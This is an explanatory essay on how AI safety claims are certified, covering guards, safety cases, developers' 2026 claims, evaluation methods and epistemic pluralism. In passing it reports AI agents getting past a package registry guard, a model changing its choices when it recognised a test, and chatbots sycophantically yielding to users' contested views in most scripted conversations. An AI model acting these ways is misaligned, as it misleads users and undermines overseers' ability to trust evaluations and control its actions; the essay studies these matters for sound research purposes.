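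For general-purpose AI, the main objection is that many harms have no simple check. A guard can compare a drone's position with a boundary, but no short program can decide whether a reply is making a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot. Another language model could judge such replies, but someone would have to establish how reliable that judge is, and it may miss the same problems as the model it checks.

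Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards need well-defined safety requirements, since a guard can't detect a violation without them. For general-purpose systems they put more weight on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure, but they don't consider it suitable where a failure would be irreversible.

The objection is stronger for harm done by words than for harm done by actions. Paying money, deleting files and connecting to a network all pass through ordinary software, where a guard can block them. As more models work as agents, more of the serious risks come from actions. But a guard has to be well built as well as simple. Hundreds of agents got past the package registry, which was also ordinary software.

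### What developers and officials claimed in 2026

Most public claims from 2026 are quite different from the hospital's. OpenAI says one of its controls, a central system for research jobs, can stop a frontier model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports rates from an audit of the model. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into making future models more capable. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI as a whole, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

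| Claim | Kind | Scope | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 35-second stop | A bounded claim about a control | Research jobs that run frontier models | How long people take to notice a problem and give the order |
| Anthropic's finding that signs of test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts | A measured rate | One audit of one model | Whether the choices got better or worse, and what happens in real use |
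| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A promise about conduct | New frontier models, and only their use in capability research | Whether the model is safe, during the wait or after it |
| Bengio and colleagues on the state of safeguards | General findings about the field | General-purpose AI | How safe any particular system is |

OpenAI can test the 35-second figure directly by ordering a stop, and the same mechanism applies whatever the model is doing, so this is one of the better-supported claims. But it covers only the last step, after the order to stop. In the September incident, the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours, so a faster switch would have saved little of that time.

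OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", and the company has not claimed to have finished them for its models. It wants structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) can continue. It accepts that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

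Under the procedure OpenAI set out in November, a model and its safeguards must pass one review before staff can use the model outside the research environment and another before the public can use it. According to 日本時事新聞, the document also states that developers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Stating this limit openly helps outsiders see which parts of the safety case matter most.

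Reviews are better evidence if some models fail them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision shows that the company will sometimes hold a model back. But readers can't tell from that phrase alone which requirement the model missed, by how much, or what a passing model has achieved.

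Definitions can narrow a claim without most readers noticing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "systemic" risks from models that fall under California's and the EU's rules for the most capable AI. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* explains that the company counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A model whose systemic risk is found acceptable could therefore still cause many smaller harms, including every harm in the shop's safety case.

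Anthropic's own records could show whether the company kept Amodei's promise, without the sampling that a test score depends on. Keeping the promise would give researchers two weeks to study a new model before it helps to build the next. Unlike a test score, though, the wait provides no evidence about what they will find.

The claims by Bengio and colleagues are the broadest and among the easiest to support. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* summarises two of them: current ways of managing risk "remain fallible", and some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour. Both are claims that something exists, so a few well-documented examples are enough to support them. They give a hospital good reason to be careful but don't help it choose between two models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines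 AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* notes that Bengio and colleagues' report also leaves the choice of policy to governments.

Outsiders have had little access to the evidence behind developers' claims. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot could supply the critics that Bloomfield and Rushby want for every safety case, if the assessors are free to publish objections that OpenAI dislikes.

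### Read too broadly or trusted too little

People tend to drop the limits of a safety claim when they repeat it. The hospital's paragraph becomes "under 1 in 1,000 errors" in a sales brochure, and then "approved by hospitals". Even though nobody has lied, a clinic that treats children may buy the model because of a test that excluded children. The term "safety case" carries a similar risk, because people associate it with aircraft and may assume that an AI company's evidence is as strong, even when the company says it isn't.

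Careful wording can make a safety claim harder to misapply. "Made no errors in 3,000 summaries of adults' notes" is almost as short as "has an error rate below 1 in 1,000", but it includes the main exclusion by specifying adults' notes. A buyer can also ask for the full claim and compare the setting it covers with their own. Patients will never see the claim, so they still depend on the buyer to read it properly.

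Demanding certainty in response to such misuse, as some people do, would rule out airliners. Regulators certify them when analysis, testing and experience indicate that catastrophic failure is extremely unlikely, then require airlines to report incidents so that engineers can correct what the analysis missed. That standard would also obscure useful differences between systems that lack proofs. If one chatbot gives no wrong answers to 10,000 questions and another gives 300, the shop should choose the first, even without proof that it will never give a wrong answer.

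Waiting for a much better system can also lead to deaths. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and that even 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster. If driverless cars replaced every human driver and caused 320 deaths a year, almost 2,900 fewer people would die each year. Bloomfield and Rushby think public reaction may still force companies to make driverless cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

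This argument for accepting imperfect evidence works when people know roughly how large the remaining risk is and can tolerate it. A shop can budget for wrong refunds, and a country can compare road deaths before and after a change. For AI failures that might threaten humanity's survival, Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively suggest a target failure rate of about one in a trillion. No developer has evidence close to that strong. A few thousand clean tests fall short by a factor of hundreds of millions, so someone can reject a claim of safety based on them without demanding certainty.

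## Whether several standards of evidence should coexist

A test that is good enough for a shop may fall far short of what a hospital needs, and even the hospital's standard would not satisfy someone worried about human extinction. Epistemic pluralism is the view that more than one method or standard of evidence can be legitimate for the same question. People can be pluralists about methods, about how much proof is enough, or about who has a say in what counts as a failure.

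A pluralist about methods would let testers use random samples, attacks by experts and proofs about the code around the hospital's model to judge whether it summarises patients' notes well enough to use. A pluralist about standards of proof would accept that one hospital may reasonably require 95% confidence that the error rate is low while another requires 99%.

A pluralist about who decides would let patients as well as doctors define what counts as an error. Suppose a model summarising a patient's old notes copies the phrase "drug-seeking". Doctors may mark the summary as correct because it matches the notes, while patients may call it an error because the label can make the next doctor doubt that the pain is real.

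None of these views implies relativism, the position that every standard is as good as any other. MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, discusses a popular version of relativism, which holds that science is just one of many "equally valid" ways of knowing the world. The terms can be confusing because Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, uses "epistemic pluralism" for one of the theses of relativism, that there are many fundamentally different systems of evidence and no facts make any of them more correct than the others.

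Pluralists in the weaker sense can still call a standard bad. If a hospital buys a model because the brochure looks professional, a pluralist can say that the hospital used a bad standard, while a relativist can only say that the purchase was unjustified by other people's standards. The distinction between the two views is less clear in philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021), many relativists also accept standards that hold within a context.

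### What the limits of certification support

The limits of certification seem to favour using several standards of evidence rather than one. No feasible procedure certifies every system on every input, different methods find different failures, and failures do more harm in some settings than in others.

The first premise is a good reason to state the scope of every claim, but it doesn't make all limited procedures equally good. Suppose two hospitals both want to keep out models with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or more. One requires 300 summaries without an error and the other requires 3,000. A model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the first test 74% of the time and the second 5%. Neither test covers every input, but the second is much better at keeping out such models.

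The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1994), in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, argues for a similar limit on the laws of physics. Newton's laws predict the fall of a coin from a window very well, but nobody can use them to predict where a banknote will land when the wind carries it across a square, an example she takes from Otto Neurath. Cartwright argues that the success of mechanics in situations physicists can model accurately is no evidence that it governs all the others. That success therefore doesn't support the common view that forces from the wind's particles fix the banknote's path, even if the calculation is too hard.

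Cartwright calls her view local realism. It differs from relativism because she is willing to grant that a law is literally true within its domain. Her critics can answer that the laws still apply to the banknote, and that we lack a model of it because its path is complicated. We don't need to settle this dispute for AI. One mechanism, the model's weights, produces both the shop's letters and the hospital's summaries. But nobody can yet work out from those weights how the model will treat patients' notes, so the hospital still needs its own tests.

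She also explains that aeroplanes are easier to predict than banknotes because engineers design planes to fit models they know work, but can't redesign the banknote. Similarly, the shop can design its short refund-limiting program to fit such models, but it can't choose what its customers ask.

### Different methods, different failures

The second premise is well supported. Burden and colleagues sorted the papers in their survey of AI evaluation into six approaches.

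| Approach | Papers | What evaluators can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | Which system does better on the same tasks | Failures on other tasks, or a score inflated by training on the test |
| Evals, such as red-teaming | 13 | Specific failures that developers can fix | Failures that nobody managed to provoke |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | An underlying ability that explains many results | Abilities that do not fit theories of human psychology |
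| Exploratory | 18 | Whether one hypothesis about a system's behaviour holds | How the system behaves overall |
| Real-world impact | 4 | What changes when people use the system | The newest systems, because trials are slow |
| Testing and formal verification | 10 | Guarantees, or limits on how badly a system performs | Systems that nobody understands well enough to analyse |

A few papers count towards more than one approach. Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety, mostly from the previous five years, so the numbers are only a rough guide to what evaluators do. They recommend combining approaches but found few combinations in use apart from benchmarks with red-teaming.

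Most of these methods can coexist because they measure different things. A model can score 99% on a benchmark and still fail within an hour against an expert attacker, and both results can be right. When two methods measure the same thing, one may be better. For example, OpenAI's replays of old conversations predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more common after a release better than its difficult test prompts did.

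The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang (2016), in *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism*, makes a more ambitious case for variety, arguing that each field of science should maintain several systems of practice, meaning sets of methods and activities with their own aims. Tolerating several systems is rational, in his view, because nobody can foresee which line of research will succeed. Letting them interact brings further benefits. Satellite navigation, for example, uses Newtonian physics for the orbits, quantum mechanics for the atomic clocks and relativity to correct those clocks, and it treats the earth as flat when giving directions.

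Chang's argument is a good reason to fund several kinds of AI evaluation, but a weaker one for letting developers release systems under several standards. This is because a scientist who keeps working on a doubtful theory mostly risks wasting time, while a hospital that relies on a doubtful test puts patients at risk.

### Different costs, different pass marks

The third premise is also true. Burden and colleagues say that a company building self-driving cars needs strong guarantees, while one whose software classifies pictures of pets can rely on a benchmark of representative photographs. But a single standard can produce different pass marks. A doctor who gives a child a smaller dose than an adult may be applying one rule about body weight. Similarly, the shop and the hospital could both follow the rule "keep the expected harm below a limit that the people affected accept" and arrive at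 3% and 1 in 1,000.

The three premises therefore support using several methods and several pass marks. To show that different standards of proof can also be legitimate for the same question, a pluralist has to explain why nobody can rank those standards.

Boghossian's argument against relativism suggests a way to rank standards of evidence. A standard consists of principles such as "observations of this kind justify beliefs of that kind", and accepting the standard normally means believing its principles. Each principle is an absolute claim about what justifies what, but relativists hold that no such claim is true, so they can't believe the principles of their own standard.

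The philosopher Gideon Rosen suggested that relativists could defend their view by treating a standard as a set of instructions for what to believe given particular evidence. People would accept the instructions because following them reliably leads to true beliefs. Boghossian answers that whether an instruction is correct then depends on whether it really is reliable, so some standards are better than others after all.

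A reliable test of an AI system rarely passes systems that should fail and rarely fails systems that should pass. Measuring how often tests make each mistake can rule out many standards of evidence, but sometimes more than one remains. Suppose the hospital can require either 3,000 summaries without an error or about 4,740 with at most one. A model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each test. A good model with an error rate of 1 in 5,000 passes the first test 55% of the time and the second 75% of the time. The second test rejects fewer good models, but doctors have to check 58% more summaries. A hospital with few doctors to spare could reasonably choose the first test, and a larger hospital could choose the second.

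### Who decides what counts as a failure

People can rank tests by reliability only once they agree on what the tests should detect. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, faced this problem when they measured how chatbots handle disagreement. In each scripted conversation, a user asked for guidance while expressing a view, often a contested one, and then insisted on it without new evidence. Three paid coders from outside the research team judged whether the chatbot changed its position and, if so, whether there was a good reason for the change.

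Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Coders judged only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's to be principled. The researchers wrote the prompts to put pressure on the models, so these are not rates for ordinary conversations.

The results also depend on what counts as a good reason. Coders agreed too little about this in a trial run, so the researchers tightened the rules. Coders then had to quote words from the reply to support a verdict of "principled", and they counted ambiguous cases as giving in. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe their figures for principled changes as upper bounds, but counting ambiguous cases against the model should make those figures too low, if anything.

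Vishwarupe and colleagues describe two rubrics that could score the same reply differently. A conservative rubric accepts a change of position only if the model cites peer-reviewed evidence, while a permissive one also accepts personal experience, Indigenous knowledge or moral intuition. Suppose a user reports that a medicine makes them too dizzy to work, and the model changes its advice for that reason. If the reply meets the other requirements, it gets full marks under the permissive rubric and zero under the conservative one. They suggest reporting the range of scores, stating whose perspective a rubric represents, or choosing judges whose standards match those of the users.

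Comparing how reliable the evidence is can settle part of this disagreement. For example, a patient's own report is good evidence that they feel dizzy, but poor evidence of how often the medicine makes people dizzy. Reliability can't settle whether copying the phrase "drug-seeking" into a summary is an error, because that depends on what people want from the summary.

The people affected may also object to the categories in a test. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes systems that offer varied answers from procedures that let people change the questions. In one example, 12 people labelled 100 city scenes on 30 dimensions, and researchers compared the labels with those of seven AI models. On some dimensions, the people disagreed with one another more than chance would predict. An accuracy score means little on those dimensions because there is no stable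 human answer to compare with the model's.

In another case, participants linked an inclusive street to qualities such as acceptance and belonging. A model trained on their street ratings could instead reward whatever looked attractive in photographs. Both cases come from Mushkani's own earlier projects, and he uses them to illustrate how such problems arise, not to show how common they are. He interviewed 11 experts to refine his concepts, but nobody has yet shown that his proposed audit method improves decisions.

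*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, gives several reasons to involve affected communities. These communities know things that technical documents leave out, they can offset developers' conflicts of interest, and their involvement can make decisions more legitimate. These are good reasons to let patients help define what counts as an error, but not to adopt a separate statistical standard for them. Once everyone agrees on the definition, the number of random samples needed for a given level of confidence is the same for patients and doctors.

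Consulting enough people is slow, so some researchers want AI agents to stand in for people with different perspectives. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 participants preferred a simplified version of this process to one that used a single AI. Their preference doesn't show that the agents represented anyone accurately, and the paper recommends using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it.

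### What AI safety should include

Researchers also disagree about which failures AI safety should cover. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to treating the field as mainly about existential risk from advanced AI. They worry that this excludes researchers with other concerns and leads people who doubt predictions of existential risk to resist safety measures. They propose an "epistemically inclusive and pluralistic" conception of the field, while accepting that existential risk deserves study.

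Their evidence is a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, selected from 2,783 that they found through two databases and the references of influential work. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the papers that directly discussed existential risk.

These counts are weak evidence of priorities in 2026. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most preprints and online forums, where researchers publish much of their work on advanced AI. The search terms included "robust", which favours papers on noisy data. The review shows that safety research covers many kinds of failure, but it doesn't show that each kind needs its own standard of evidence.

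A single definition can cover a broad field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for one conception that includes social harms, such as bias and surveillance, as well as catastrophic ones, such as large-scale terrorism. Under that conception, researchers could still use surveys to study bias and controlled experiments to study AI assistance with weapons.

### Easy standards, comparisons and severe harms

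Allowing several standards lets developers choose the easiest one. Even if the standards are equally strict, trying several gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck, just as retesting new versions does.

Developers could reduce this problem by naming the standard before they test and by publishing every failure. It would also help if a buyer or regulator chose the standard. These remedies are harder to enforce when a developer sets the standard for its own releases, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

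Having several standards also makes results harder to compare. Burden and colleagues point out that "capability evaluation" already means different things to different people. Developers and regulators use these evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, while companies considering adopting it want to know whether it can do a particular job. Two certificates with the same name may therefore certify different things.

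If reports published the counts behind each verdict, such as "two errors in 3,000 random summaries", buyers could apply any pass mark, which they cannot do if they see only "certified". The reports would have to define an error in the same way, so even people who favour several standards need some common rules.

Nineteenth-century chemistry is an encouraging precedent. In 1800, experimenters used electricity to split water and found that hydrogen and oxygen appeared at separate wires, in later experiments as much as three feet apart. Nobody could explain how the hydrogen and oxygen from a single particle of water could appear so far from each other. As Chang recounts, chemists disagreed about the explanation for a century, but their experimental practices became fairly stable and standardised, and the field flourished. They could argue about theories because they largely agreed on how to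 do the experiments.

The most serious objection to purely local standards is that some harms affect people outside the setting. A model that drafts the shop's letters perfectly might also help someone make a biological weapon. The test would not detect this, and the potential victims had no part in writing the shop's standard.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that how far researchers expect dangers to spread across settings depends partly on what they think intelligence is. Those who see it as one universal capacity tend to combine scores from many fields, worry about superintelligence and look for general solutions. Others see it as many separate abilities, each suited to its surroundings. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking distance and direction, which works on featureless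 ground but would work badly in a forest. These researchers prefer separate tests and safeguards for each context.

The objection about severe harms holds on either view, because someone who steals a model needs only one dangerous ability, whether or not it comes from a general ability. A pluralist should therefore accept that some requirements must apply everywhere.

### A common minimum with local additions

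One proposal is to set a common minimum that every system of a certain kind must meet. Each setting may add requirements but not remove any. Developers could still look for a setting with an easy local standard, but their systems would have to meet the minimum there too.

The objections suggest what a shared standard should contain. To make results comparable, it could require developers to report counts, definitions and sampling methods in the same form. To limit shopping for lenient tests, it could cap the chance of passing a bad system and require developers to choose the test in advance. For severe harms, it could require tests of dangerous abilities, but only for models that might plausibly have them, so software that sorts pictures of pets wouldn't need to be tested for whether it can help with weapons.

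A minimum can also exclude some local standards. Mushkani argues that pluralism has limits, and that a model of public spaces should not adopt a notion of safety that treats the presence of marginalised people as a risk. He wants whoever sets such a limit to give public reasons, record dissent and allow appeals. He calls the result a provisional consensus, because people can act on it now and revise it later.

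Common requirements have drawbacks. Developers may stop at the minimum even in settings that need much more. Each extra test also creates another chance to reject a good system. If ten independent tests each wrongly reject 5% of good systems, together they reject about 40%. A local rule can also conflict with the minimum, for example if the minimum requires developers to keep every conversation and a hospital's privacy rules forbid it.

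If everyone has to use the same test, a flaw in that test affects every system. The minimum standard should therefore specify what developers must show and how reliable their evidence must be, while leaving them some choice of method. That would preserve some of the variety that Chang values without accepting weak evidence.

### Two standards and one model

Even with a common minimum, two reasonable standards can lead to different verdicts on the same system. Suppose the hospital tests a new version of its model on 3,000 random summaries and finds two errors. The hospital's safety committee wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The upper 95% confidence limit is about 2.1 in 1,000, so the model fails the committee's standard.

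The emergency doctors propose a different standard. Junior doctors write the summaries now and make errors in 5 out of every 1,000, so the emergency doctors want strong evidence that the model makes fewer. The model passes easily, because at the junior doctors' rate 3,000 summaries would contain about 15 errors, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be below 1 in 20,000.

Both sides accept the same data and have calculated correctly. The committee asks whether the risk is below a fixed limit, while the doctors ask whether it is lower than the present risk. If one error in 20 causes serious harm, junior doctors' errors seriously harm about five patients a year across 20,000 summaries. The model's errors would seriously harm about two, even at the upper limit for its error rate.

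That is a strong argument for the doctors' standard, but the committee has arguments too. If hundreds of hospitals use the same model, one flaw could harm patients in all of them at once. Junior doctors who stop writing summaries may also lose the skill, which would make it hard to stop using the model. And a model that only has to beat a poor alternative could stay in use long after a better one became available.

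More testing may end the disagreement. If the model keeps making two errors in every 3,000 summaries, it will meet the committee's standard after about 25,000 summaries. If its true error rate is 2 in 1,000, more tests will only make both sides surer of their verdicts. The hospital will then have to decide how to weigh the patients it could protect now against the committee's concerns.

Patients may reject the error count that both sides accept. Suppose another 60 of the 3,000 summaries repeat labels such as "drug-seeking", and patients' representatives count these as errors. The model's error rate is then about 2%, which clearly fails the committee's standard. We can't know whether the model still passes the doctors' standard until someone counts the same labels in the junior doctors' summaries.
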